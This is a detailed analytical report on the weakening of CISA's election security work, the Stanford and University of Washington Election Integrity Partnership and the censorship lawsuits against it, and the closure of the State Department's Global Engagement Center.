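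The documents partly support the view that CISA lost the rest of its program because of the reporting of posts, since the review that led to the pause began with the order on censorship. Critics had also linked the two earlier. A March 2023 headline in the conservative outlet Just the News described the Center for Internet Security as a "DHS-funded nonprofit censoring election info" that "also provides cybersecurity to election offices". After that, anyone who wanted to punish the reporting of posts could do so by defunding the cybersecurity work.

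But Trump had fired Krebs over the agency's statements about the 2020 result, and the 2025 memorandum cited them again. Most likely, the reporting of posts gave officials their stated reason, while the public rebuttals were much of the motive. If so, CISA would probably have been in trouble even if it had never reported a post, because it would still have told the public that Trump lost a sound election. An agency responsible for election security could hardly have avoided saying so when the president was claiming fraud, but it could have avoided reporting posts, which gave its opponents a second and better argument.

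The cuts extended beyond the election staff. By early 2026 CISA had lost a third of its workforce, about 1,000 people, and had laid off nearly everyone in the division that dealt with companies and other outside partners, according to Security Management's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes*, a trade magazine article that draws on CyberScoop's reporting. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director in Trump's second term. Trump's first nomination of Sean Plankey drew objections from both parties, and the Senate did not act on it. Trump nominated him again in January 2026.

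### The money that Congress voted

The Center for Internet Security first announced that it no longer supported the EI-ISAC, then decided to charge membership fees to keep it running. Membership costs a small office around $1,000, which Paul Lux, the Florida elections supervisor who chairs the EI-ISAC, called "nearly impossible" for some offices to find. Several states had also banned private funding of election offices, so the center had to advise officials to consult a lawyer before accepting its free services. Lux urged offices to sign up anyway and argue about the money later.

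Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?* reported that about 500 election offices had joined by late 2025, far fewer than the 3,400 members in 2022. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 2022 count included some companies and a state can now buy a membership that covers its counties. The wider center has done better. By February 2026, it had about 3,000 individual organizations as paying members, and states as different as Texas and Vermont had joined or were about to, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026).

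The fees have not replaced everything. In November 2024, Maine's cybersecurity staff learned of harmful websites through the EI-ISAC's Election Day meeting room, an online call open to members in every state, and blocked them before they could do damage. DHS supplied the platform. In November 2025 there was no meeting room, and members got a written report every two hours.

Congress tried to reverse the decision in April 2026, with an instruction that covered the regional advisers as well as the EI-ISAC. NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026) describes the $39.6 million as covering a range of election security efforts, and the sum is about four times what CISA had cut from both sharing centers in March 2025. The September letter in which Padilla and Morelle complained that the money had not arrived, published by Senator Padilla's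 office (2026), can give the impression that all of it was for the EI-ISAC.

The letter weakened its case by asking CISA to protect elections from "cyber and mis- and disinformation threats". Defenders of the EI-ISAC most needed to keep cybersecurity separate from work on mis- and disinformation, and an official who wanted to withhold the money could point to that phrase.

Congress also cut hundreds of millions of dollars from CISA's budget in the same year as the instruction, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. The president's 2027 budget request would cut another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs, Clark and Mannix (2026) reported for ProPublica in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

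### The November 2026 elections

In early August 2026, two CISA officials joined a call with secretaries of state from both parties. Steve Simon, Minnesota's Democratic secretary of state, thought the officials wanted to rebuild relations, and he appreciated that. Adrian Fontes, Arizona's Democratic secretary of state, told them he did not trust them and later said they had admitted it was too late to do anything for 2026.

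On September 24, 40 days before the vote, CISA published a 13-page election security plan that DHS had promised for mid-August. In it, CISA offered free services on request, as it had in earlier years, and wrote that the department had "consistently supported" such help. But *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that officials in numerous states had told the Associated Press they had not been able to get live exercises or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system to find its weak points. Simon's office expected to pay private companies about $250,000 for those tests. Geoff Hale, who used to work on election security at CISA, told CNN in August that there was already a gap of 14 to 18 months in the information reaching election offices.

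CISA was due to be largely absent on Election Day, so states relied on alternatives they had put together. Georgia gets much of its scanning from its emergency management agency, California's election offices have turned to state agencies, and the EI-ISAC had planned to run a meeting room with private vendors. David Becker, who directs the nonpartisan Center for Election Innovation and Research, said in September that "no state, red or blue" was relying on the federal government for this help. That was slightly too strong, since Arizona still planned to accept some federal help on Election Day, but it describes the general position well.

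### Why some states now hesitate to ask

In 2017, state officials feared that the federal government would use security to gain influence over their elections. Some now have the same fear, with more specific reasons. ProPublica counted roughly two dozen people Trump had installed in posts that could affect elections, ten of whom had worked to reverse the 2020 result. *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (Parks 2026), published by NPR in June, reported that some voting officials saw the department as a possible danger.

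This makes them less willing to share information with CISA. After hackers breached an Arizona election website in the summer of 2025, Fontes went to the National Guard and state intelligence units instead of CISA, according to Inside Telecom's *Cyberattack on Arizona Election Site, as CISA Faces Staff, Funding Cuts*. He asked how he could give sensitive information to an agency that had been "gutted and politicized". Three election technology companies, speaking only anonymously, told Votebeat they had cut back on sharing information with CISA. Crane, the former clerk whom Krebs and Masterson had won over, asked why a vendor would "ever share a vulnerability" without knowing it would stay confidential.

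Such caution hurts every state. Some of the warnings states used to receive came from federal intelligence, but others began with an attack reported by another state, and there will be fewer of those if officials keep quiet. Ryan Macias, an election security expert and former CISA contractor, expects states to become selective if direct services return. They might accept a scan or a building inspection but not disclose their known weaknesses. Other industries already deal with CISA this way, so the partnership would be reduced more than broken.

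### CISA on the five measures

CISA has survived and may recover. According to the left-leaning site Raw Story (*GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump*, 2026), Republicans in Congress were moving in July 2026 to restore CISA's money and staff after an unreleased OpenAI model attacked a company. This would rescue the agency's general cybersecurity work, but the election program might get little of the money or staff. The EI-ISAC also still exists, but as a subscription service.

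Election security work is now fragmented, and the support an election office gets depends on its own budget or on how much its state provides. Pennsylvania officials had called the old federal services "particularly invaluable" to rural areas that could not replace them. CISA now disavows the role that included running Rumor Control and forwarding social media posts to platforms.

CISA has fared worst at keeping its people. Its regional advisers had spent years building relationships with local clerks, and election offices that can no longer reach them will look for help elsewhere. Denise Merrill, a Connecticut Democrat who led the secretaries of state in opposing the 2017 designation and later came to value the partnership, thinks it will take "generations" to replace, if anyone replaces it at all. That may be too pessimistic, since the first version enrolled every state in less than two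 years.

Despite its limited independence, CISA could still publish a conclusion in 2020 that the president hated, though its director then lost his job. *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine* (Clark and Mannix, October 2026) reported that the appointees also wanted CISA to hack the machine. Testing voting machines is proper work for a security agency, but state officials would have good reason to doubt the results of a secret test requested by appointees of a president who says that voting is vulnerable.

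Acceptance by both parties is harder to judge. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told NOTUS that his state had benefited from regular coordination with CISA. Democrats have become the agency's loudest critics, for reasons opposite to those of the Republicans who accused it of censorship. After the midterms, News From The States' *Incoming Democratic Congress fuels hope of more federal dollars for elections* (2026) reported that some election officials hoped for steadier federal help from the new Congress. Lux still thinks local offices need federal help, but he suggested that another agency, such as the US Election Assistance Commission, whose commissioners come from both parties, might do better than CISA.

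## The Stanford and University of Washington election research centers, 2020–2026

In 2020 no federal agency was responsible for correcting false claims that Americans spread about their own elections, although CISA was passing some complaints to social media companies. To help fill this gap, two university centers founded in 2019 ran the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP). They were the Stanford Internet Observatory, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, and the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public (CIP). Their partners were Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

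Both centers later faced House investigators, online abuse and the same censorship lawsuit. By mid-2024 the Stanford center had lost its leaders and was giving up its election work, while the Washington center had about 20 researchers and was tracking rumors in that year's presidential race.

### Tickets, tips and reports to platforms

The idea for the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) came from four Stanford students who had volunteered as interns at CISA, according to the project's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021). Local officials could call CISA about a hacked computer but had nobody to help them assess a false rumor about their polling places. The students took the problem to the leaders of the Stanford Internet Observatory. The organizers presented a plan to CISA on July 9, 2020 and formed the partnership on July 26, 100 days before the election. The four member organizations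 relied on good faith and never made the EIP a legal entity.

The centers limited their work to false information about how to vote, attempts to deter people from voting, encouragement to commit fraud, and claims that undermined the results without evidence. They excluded remarks about a candidate's character or actions. Claims that undermined the results made up 72 percent of the cases and required the most judgment. An analyst can look up the date of an election, but has to decide whether a post about discarded ballots reports a real incident or exaggerates it.

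Analysts, most of them students, logged each rumor in a "ticket", a case file in ordinary project-management software. One ticket could cover a single post or hundreds of links. A junior analyst saved copies of the posts, looked for a fact-check and decided whether the rumor was within scope. A senior analyst then traced where it started and how it spread, and a manager chose whether to publish something about it, keep watching or contact the platforms. Eight companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, had staff with access to the software. The EIP's rule was to add a company to a ticket only when a post appeared to break that company's published policies.

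Outsiders could send tips to the EIP. On October 13, 2020, a civil society group reported a Facebook post that gave voters well-meant advice about marks on ballots, which was wrong in some places. An analyst found that people were copying the text word for word onto other platforms. A colleague tagged Facebook and Twitter, and a manager added the Center for Internet Security, which ran the EI-ISAC, so that it could alert election officials. The system looks useful in this case, which the EIP chose to show it at its best.

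The Center for Internet Security filed 16 percent of all tickets, passing on reports from state and local election officials. Other tips came from the NAACP, the State Department's Global Engagement Center and the Democratic National Committee. Renée DiResta, who was the observatory's research manager and helped lead the project, wrote in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) that the EIP had told both national parties they were free to send tips.

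Between September 3 and November 19, 2020, the Election Integrity Partnership handled 639 tickets within its scope, 142 of them on Election Day. It brought an outside organization into 363 of the tickets and reported about 4,800 links to platforms. Twitter, Google, Facebook and TikTok each answered at least three-quarters of the tickets that included them, but platforms visibly acted on only 35 percent of the links, by removing them, labeling them or putting a warning in front of them.

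The 35 percent is only a rough measure of the EIP's influence. It may include posts that users deleted themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack* (2023). The researchers also could not see whether a company had shown a post to fewer people. Sometimes a company had acted on its own, as when Facebook labeled a post hours before the EIP reported it.

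The ticket figures also leave out the EIP's influence on the platforms' rules. The EIP published comparisons of 15 platforms' election policies and updated them as the companies made changes. Stamos said that this "creates a lot of pressure inside of the companies", as quoted by Weingarten (2023) for the news site RealClearInvestigations.

### How a count of tweets became a charge of censorship

The best-known number in the case against the EIP, about 22 million tweets, came from a separate count the researchers made after the election. They counted tweets that had mentioned any of the ten most viral rumors they had tracked, according to Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri*. The total measured how much people had discussed subjects such as Dominion, the voting machine company that featured in many fraud claims.

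In October 2022, ADN America (2022), a news site following up a series in Just the News, wrote that the EIP's efforts to censor had "impacted nearly 22 million tweets" and, in the same sentence, gave a 35 percent success rate. That rate would mean 7.7 million tweets if applied to the 22 million, but only about 1,700 links if applied to the 4,800 that the EIP had reported. Many people had shared some of those links, so the platforms' actions affected more than 1,700 tweets, but we cannot work out how many from the 22 million figure.

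According to DiResta, Mike Benz's foundation then presented the 22 million as tweets that the EIP had got censored to tilt the election. Taibbi and Shellenberger took up the story, Musk amplified it, and Jordan used the accusations to justify subpoenas. DiResta was one of the people they accused, so her account is not independent, but its order of events fits the dated documents. In May 2023 America First Legal, a group run by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, announced a lawsuit with a press release saying that the EIP had "tracked" 22 million posts as misinformation. The complaint went further and alleged the censorship of "millions of social-media posts".

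In its 2021 report, the EIP stated how many links it had reported, a year before the 22 million figure began to circulate. Stanford corrected the record again in December 2023, but DiResta was still calling the figure a "zombie statistic" in July 2026.

The phrase "censorship industrial complex" came into wide use after the number. It spread through the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk gave selected journalists access to after buying the company in late 2022, and then through Taibbi and Shellenberger's testimony to Congress in March 2023. The phrase let critics describe federal agencies, technology companies and a project staffed by students as parts of a single system. Mollie Hemingway, editor-in-chief of The Federalist, used it when Weingarten told her that the EIP had flagged one of her tweets, which linked to an opinion piece on voter fraud.

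That November, Jordan's committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a 104-page staff report. It described the EIP as a way for the government to "launder its censorship activities" and dismissed the whole field as "pseudoscience". The committee also made demands of people who had nothing to do with the EIP. It subpoenaed Mike Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for messages about suppressing content on subjects including Hunter Biden's laptop and a conservative satire site's jokes. "We literally had no communications about any of those things", Wagner said. At Stanford, the requests covered undergraduates, and the committee published students' names, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*.

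### A way around the First Amendment?

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so private researchers may ask a company to take down any content. Critics reply that the EIP was too close to the government to claim that freedom. Most false claims about an election are lawful speech, and critics argue that if officials may not suppress them directly, they should not be able to do so through a university.

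The EIP's own report gives this argument some support. The project's founders wrote that the First Amendment would probably prevent law enforcement from acting against election disinformation that began in the United States, and they listed this among the reasons officials lacked a partner. A critic can read that passage as a plan to evade the law. Weingarten reported that DiResta had spoken of "very real First Amendment questions" in describing the gap, but DiResta denies ever saying that the project was meant to get around them.

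Weingarten also read spreadsheets that Stanford had given to a House committee, which covered nearly 400 tickets. About 10 percent of the tickets showed signs of involvement by federal officials, and that share rose above a quarter when Weingarten added documents from a lawsuit against the government. Nearly a quarter of the tickets had started with the EI-ISAC, which is consistent with the EIP's figure of 16 percent because both come to about 100 tickets. The word "recommend", or a variant, appeared more than 100 times in the comments. Nearly all the tickets concerned Americans' speech. Weingarten is not a neutral reader of the data, having testified at the hearing that led the committee to request it, but these figures are specific.

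One of the tickets concerned a tweet by President Trump about whether early voters could change their votes. The EIP and CISA reported it to Twitter separately, and an analyst noted that the EIP had "heard back from Twitter through CISA", which suggests the project was not wholly independent. Twitter replied that the tweet broke no rule and did not take it down. CISA was part of Trump's own administration, so this does not look much like a government silencing its opponents.

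A tweet about voting machines better supports the critics' case. An election official told the EIP that the tweet was false because it "vastly overstates the scope of the problem". The EIP and CISA each reported it, and it came down. No archived copy exists, so nobody can judge whether the official was right. The EIP also flagged a tweet about Philadelphia's ballot envelopes by Ron Coleman, a conservative lawyer, who had since qualified it in a reply. Coleman learned of the flag only later and asked, "Why didn't they confront me instead of 'telling on me'?"

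The project was accused of being a front for CISA, and links between their staffs, though not improper, made their separation harder to believe. Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, founded a consulting firm with Stamos soon after the 2020 election. Matt Masterson left CISA for a fellowship at the observatory. CISA's next director appointed Stamos and the CIP's co-founder, Kate Starbird, to an advisory committee.

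Stanford argued in its Supreme Court brief that its researchers had their own First Amendment right to study false claims and tell anyone about them, including the government. On its website, the university compared the EIP's reports to a letter asking an editor for a correction, which the editor is free to ignore, and noted that the platforms took no action on 65 percent of the links. It also noted that a Trump appointee ran CISA in 2020 and that the EIP received no federal money for its research that year. As for bias, the EIP found that accounts supporting Trump's inaccurate claims had made more false statements than others. In the sample Weingarten read, no right-leaning group had sent a tip. InfluenceWatch, which is critical of the EIP, says no evidence emerged of collusion with a government agency, though most of the flagged links came from right-of-center sources.

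The comparison with a letter to the editor fits well for a post that a student found and reported. It fits less well for a complaint that an election official sent through the CISA-funded EI-ISAC and that reached Twitter while CISA was making the same complaint. Stanford also overstated its case when it said that CISA had no involvement in the EIP's creation. The EIP's own report says that the founders assembled the coalition "in consultation with CISA". The CIP was more careful in March 2023, when it said that CISA did not "found, fund, or otherwise control" the project. But its statement that CISA had sent the EIP no content to analyze is true only if the EI-ISAC counts as separate from CISA, which funded it.

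Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, objected to projects that combat false claims "in alliance with the government and corporate offices", but not to academics who study those claims. Critics now make the same complaint about AI testing. The evidence does not show that the government ran the EIP or threatened companies that ignored its tickets. But the EIP put research, officials' complaints and requests to platforms into a single system, and its defenders have struggled to separate the three ever since.

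### What the courts decided and left open

On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, ruled in Missouri v. Biden that federal agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. Two states had filed the suit during the uproar over the disinformation board. Doughty called CISA and the EIP "completely intertwined", and his injunction barred officials from working with the EIP or the observatory to suppress protected speech. DiResta says that the opinion also attributed to her an invented quotation about getting around the law. That September the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals narrowed the injunction and removed the part about the researchers.

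In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the case, by then called Murthy v. Missouri, by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To sue in federal court, a person must show a real injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court could remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions at issue, as Howe reported in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. Platforms had their own reasons to restrict posts. Barrett also wrote that the Fifth Circuit had "glossed over complexities in the evidence", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri*. The majority did not rule on whether officials had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenters considered that question and, according to National Review,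 would have granted relief to at least one plaintiff.

The case continued in Louisiana until March 23, 2026, when the Trump administration settled it by signing a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026), an online First Amendment encyclopedia entry, the decree forbids CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from directing or vetoing social media companies' decisions, or threatening to punish the companies unless they suppress protected speech. The agencies may still give companies information that those companies "are free to use as they wish", which seems to describe most of what CISA did in 2020.

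Politicians on the winning side overstated the decree. Senator Eric Schmitt's office announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the federal government censored Americans. Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. A settlement does not establish that, and in this one the government admitted no wrongdoing, according to *federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*, from the news aggregator Particle News. Particle News also reported that the decree protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and posts by officials of the two states, and that it lasts ten years, though the encyclopedia entry describes it as permanent.

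America First Legal's suit, Hines v. Stamos, was the one that targeted the researchers directly. The plaintiffs were Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist who campaigned against covid restrictions, and Jim Hoft, who runs The Gateway Pundit, a far-right news site. They sued Stanford, Stamos, DiResta, Starbird and the EIP's two other partners on behalf of what they said were millions of people. America First Legal declared "VICTORY" after Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to collect documents and testimony in December 2024.

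The records showed that Hines's posts appeared in exactly one ticket. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee had sent the EIP more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged followers to lobby their representatives to end the covid emergency. An analyst marked it out of scope. The next day Facebook removed a different post by Hines, which linked to an article called "Masks Don't Work". Hines's lawyers argued that the timing was suspicious. Doughty wrote that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar" (quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, 2026) and dismissed the case on July 1, 2026.

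Hines appealed, but Hoft did not. On November 24, 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges, all appointed by Republican presidents, upheld the dismissal of the claims against Stanford and Stamos. They held that timing alone could not connect Facebook's decision to the EIP, according to Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026). Hines's lawyers said that messages they had not obtained might contain proof, but they had never asked the lower court to order Stanford to produce them.

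The Democrats' submission is awkward for both sides. The EIP's filter worked, because an analyst recognized ordinary political advocacy and set it aside. But a party had been able to use a channel that led to Facebook to send researchers a long list that included an opponent's lawful post.

Hoft's claim was closer to what the EIP did. Nineteen tickets included material from The Gateway Pundit, and the EIP reported some of them to platforms. DiResta says the platforms sometimes found no violation, and that Twitter suspended Hoft's account only in February 2021, months after the EIP had stopped monitoring. Because Hoft did not appeal, no higher court examined this. The person who posted the tweet about voting machines would have been a stronger plaintiff than either, because that tweet came down after the EIP and CISA had both reported it.

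DiResta (2026) writes in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the censorship theory "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence". That goes too far, because Doughty accepted much of the theory in 2023 and the Fifth Circuit upheld part of his order before the Supreme Court intervened. The later rulings do establish that two plaintiffs, after three years and a search of the records, could not connect the EIP to the restrictions on their own accounts. The courts did not decide whether a private project can become an arm of the government by working this closely with officials, and they did not rule on anyone else's posts. Doughty's dismissal was also without prejudice, so another suit is possible in principle.

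### The two centers afterwards

The successful legal defense was expensive. Stamos told House investigators in June 2023 that their inquiry alone had cost Stanford nearly seven figures in legal fees and had been "pretty successful" in discouraging a study of the 2024 election. A year later, two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost the university millions of dollars, according to a Washington Post report quoted in NYU Stern's *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024). Hines v. Stamos continued for more than two years after that. DiResta is grateful that Stanford paid, and few researchers could have covered such bills themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia has offered legal help to others in the field.

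Stanford disputes that its center closed. In mid-2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory said that the university had "not shut down or dismantled" it as a result of outside pressure, and that its founding grants would soon run out. Its name, a journal, a conference and research on child safety continued under Jeff Hancock, a communication professor. The University of Washington's center told GeekWire (2024) the same month that it was continuing its rapid research on election rumors.

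Starbird said in 2023 that political pressure had "frozen communications between researchers and platforms", and the CIP stopped reporting posts to companies. It now publishes its findings, which companies can read like anyone else. One of its reports, from October 2023, examined seven X accounts that were drawing huge audiences for posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. Stanford's rumor tracking ended. *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports that the EIP's website announced it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one. The observatory said it would still study psychological questions about misinformation in 2024.

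The observatory lost most of its people. Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023, for personal reasons according to the university. In June 2024, Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract and another contract expired. Managers told others on the team of eight to look for work elsewhere. DiResta says she lost her job "because of these attacks". Stanford's denial may be accurate as worded, but grants are harder to renew when a center is under subpoena, and the Post reported that the observatory had struggled to raise money in a hostile climate. The observatory stopped the election work that critics had attacked but continued its child safety work, which suggests that money was not the only reason. A new director with other interests could also explain part of this change.

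The University of Washington kept its center's leaders, and in June 2024, days before the news from Stanford, it gave Starbird one of its main faculty awards. By honoring her publicly, the university showed House investigators and the center's staff that it was not embarrassed by the work. As a public university, Washington also has to answer public records requests, which researchers across the field called onerous, a burden that Stanford's center largely escaped.

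Both centers remained free to publish, and neither university is known to have suppressed a finding, but Stanford's researchers lost the chance to publish on elections when they lost their jobs. Washington's researchers could continue only after they stopped reporting posts to companies, which the Knight Institute's litigation director says is speech protected by the First Amendment. Republicans have not accepted either center. Jordan greeted the news from Stanford with "Free speech wins again!", and Starbird remained a defendant in Hines v. Stamos until the case ended.

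The centers' structures may explain part of the difference. Three professors had founded Washington's center and led its part of the EIP, and universities can't let professors go as easily as staff on fixed contracts. In 2020 Washington's researchers drew on a wider range of funders, including the Knight Foundation, Microsoft and federal science agencies, while Stanford's observatory named two main donors. Stanford also drew more of the attacks, since it had convened the EIP and the 2023 injunction named its center. With only two centers to compare, we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

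Both centers had received money from the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, and this became a weakness in 2025. That April the foundation announced that it would no longer support work on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe on free speech, and it cancelled hundreds of grants on this and other subjects. Jordan had made the case against this funding two years earlier, when the committee's letter to Wagner described research grants as a way to "outsource censorship to third parties". Turley had complained at the time that whenever critics dealt with one government-funded program, "another grant pops up". The new policy addressed that complaint by ending support for research as well as for any contact with platforms, although Turley had said that nobody would object to the research.

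Part of the field grew during this period. By late 2023, the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina had hired four more faculty members, using $3.8 million each from the Knight Foundation and the university. Its co-director, Darren Linvill, described much of its work as "more apolitical". He had testified in the House investigation that summer and had not heard from Congress since.

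## The State Department's Global Engagement Center, 2016–2025

In December 2016, Congress wrote the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, into the annual defense act. DHS's disinformation board never had a founding law. The center outlasted two changes of president. Congress never passed a law to abolish it, but its legal authority ran out on December 23, 2024, and it closed that day.

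### A law with an end date

President Obama created the center by executive order in March 2016 to counter terrorist groups' messages to audiences abroad. It replaced an office that dated from 2006 and had already had three names. Congress expanded the center's task twice, both times with Republicans controlling both chambers. In December 2016 it added propaganda from foreign governments. In 2018 it told the center to lead and direct the government's work in this field as well as coordinate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024).

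Congress made both changes through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that also carries many smaller measures. The 2016 act limited the center's spending to countering foreign propaganda and misinformation that threatened national security. It also included a sunset clause, which would close the center after eight years unless lawmakers renewed it.

The center had $98.7 million in fiscal 2018, including $20 million from the Defense Department, and $74.26 million in fiscal 2020. In late 2021, 117 of its 167 staff were contractors. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022) praised some of its work, such as a 2020 report that helped foreign governments recognize Russian propaganda outlets. But it also found that the center mostly supported other agencies' efforts instead of leading them as the law required. For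 nearly half its existence the center had no presidentially appointed head, so it generally had nobody to argue its case to senior officials. This left it in a weak position, since it would need Congress to act on its behalf by the end of 2024.

### From an Iran project to the Global Disinformation Index

An early warning came in 2019, when a State Department contractor that was supposed to expose Iranian propaganda was attacking American critics of President Trump. The Intercept's *State Department Cut Funding for Controversial “Iran Disinfo” Project* (2020) reported that these attacks made up much of the contractor's Twitter output. One target was Negar Mortazavi, an Iranian-American journalist in Washington. The center's head said it had ended the agreement and had never intended "to have anyone tweeting at US citizens", according to The Independent. The department nevertheless kept working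 with the project's creators.

In 2021 the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a London nonprofit, won the grant that led to the center's closure, $100,000 from a technology competition that the center ran in Paris. GDI rates websites and licenses advertising companies a list of those it considers high risk, so that they can avoid advertising there. In December 2022 it published a report on American outlets that gave The New York Times one of its best ratings and treated outlets on the right as risky, according to a Republican staff report from the House Small Business Committee (2024).

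Gabe Kaminsky of the Washington Examiner revealed the center's support for GDI on February 9, 2023. The newspaper's *Embattled State Department office skirted mandate in funding ‘censorship’ groups* notes that the paper's stories prompted the Small Business Committee's inquiry. Two other House committees also opened inquiries. The same year, Elon Musk called the center the "worst offender in U.S. government censorship & media manipulation". Fox News' *State Department's 'Global Engagement Center' accused of censoring Americans shuts its doors* (2024) repeated the quote when the center closed. A March 2023 installment of the Twitter Files was about the center.

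That December, Texas and two conservative media companies, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department, calling the center's work one of "the most egregious government operations to censor the American press". They alleged that the center had funded and promoted GDI and NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, and that both had steered advertisers away from the plaintiffs. Texas also alleged that the center had encouraged platforms to break a state law against viewpoint censorship. In May 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) let four of the five claims proceed. The judge found that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to have standing but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

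### How far the grants reached American media

Government lawyers told the court that the center had "never funded, promoted, nor encouraged" tools aimed at the plaintiffs or other Americans. The records that the House Small Business Committee obtained make that claim hard to accept in full, but they show much less than the plaintiffs alleged.

GDI's $100,000 came indirectly, from a $6 million agreement with a contractor, Park Advisors. The British government gave GDI far more, about £2.6 million, before it too withdrew. GDI proposed to use the prize to extend its software beyond English and beyond North America, which fits the center's legal purpose. The department also pointed out that the award came before GDI's report on American outlets. But GDI had said several times in its application that its work so far concentrated on English-speaking North America. The judges, who included the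 director of the center's technology team, were supposed to consider each applicant's track record. They either knew that GDI mainly rated domestic sites or had not read the application closely.

NewsGuard received $50,000 through the same contractor and said that none of its State Department money had paid for its ratings of American outlets. The plaintiffs acknowledged this statement but argued that the center's promotion of the company was enough.

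The evidence that the center promoted GDI is stronger than the evidence about money. The center paid for Disinfo Cloud, an online catalog of about 365 tools for detecting disinformation, open to federal agencies, foreign governments and technology companies. According to the center's notes of a May 2021 meeting, staff at Zoom, an American video company with many American users, asked about lists of "malign actors", and the center recommended GDI. The notes do not show that Zoom ever used GDI's list, but a federal office restricted to foreign propaganda should not have recommended a rater of domestic news sites to the company.

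Documents that the plaintiffs obtained for their lawsuit led to a more serious allegation. According to The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censor Told State Dept. Its Testing Wouldn't Focus On U.S. Audiences* (2026), staff assured a State Department official that the center's program for testing such tools "will NOT focus on US audiences", then funded a trial aimed at The Blaze, a conservative outlet in Texas. If that is right, it is the clearest breach of the center's limits after the Iran project. But this is one party's reading of the documents, and the case ended before a court could test it.

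The center also reported posts to social media companies. By 2021 it was meeting Meta monthly and Twitter quarterly. In press guidance, the center claimed that it had "never attempted to moderate content". The committee fairly disputed this, since telling a company that a post breaks its rules is a way of asking it to act. According to the committee, the reported accounts included international media outlets. In Missouri v. Biden, the Fifth Circuit removed the State Department from the injunction because it saw no evidence to justify including the department.

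Government auditors had reviewed the center's grants and missed the problem. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Global Engagement Center Federal Assistance Award Management and Monitoring* (2020) found that 38 of the 39 awards from fiscal 2018 had purposes within the law. The auditors blacked out the name of the other award's recipient, but its end date, May 31, 2019, fits the Iran project. The agreement with Park Advisors, which later passed the money to GDI, dates from the same fiscal year and must be among the 38 accepted awards. The auditors compared each award's stated purpose with the statute, which could not show what a recipient might do for its other customers. They also found that nine of the ten monitoring plans they examined were incomplete.

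Nobody can say how much the center's support for GDI cost any American outlet. GDI estimated that the sites on its exclusion list had lost $128 million in annual revenue by 2022, but it keeps the list secret and launched it in May 2020, more than a year before winning the prize. Kaminsky concludes in *Obama's 'Censorship' Office Goes Bankrupt* (2025) that the center became "a partisan enabler of speech suppression", but the evidence better supports a charge of carelessness about a legal limit, made worse by a refusal to admit it.

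The National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit that Congress funds to work abroad, had paid GDI about $757,000, far more than the center had. The endowment cut GDI off eight days after Kaminsky's first story, to avoid any perception that it was working inside the United States. At a House hearing in October 2023, the center's deputy head, Daniel Kimmage, would not call the GDI grant a mistake. Secretary of State Antony Blinken testified the following May that the allegations of censoring conservatives had no merit. A concession would not have ended the attacks, since the Small Business Committee criticized the endowment even though it had cut GDI off. But it would have given wavering Republicans a reason to think the center would choose its grantees more carefully.

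### Letting the law lapse

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, might have been persuaded. In a July 2024 letter to Blinken, he called the center's role "important" but expressed "serious reservations" about renewing it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). He asked how Congress could be sure that the center would not support similar groups again. He also doubted its usefulness, saying that its reports repeated what think tanks had already published.

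McCaul's other complaint was that the department would not answer questions. It had taken nearly eight months to reply to one of his letters. When the Small Business Committee subpoenaed grant records in June 2024, the department estimated it would need about 21 months, until around March 2026, to hand them all over. The department was asking Congress to renew the center before it expired in December 2024, about 15 months before Congress would have all the records.

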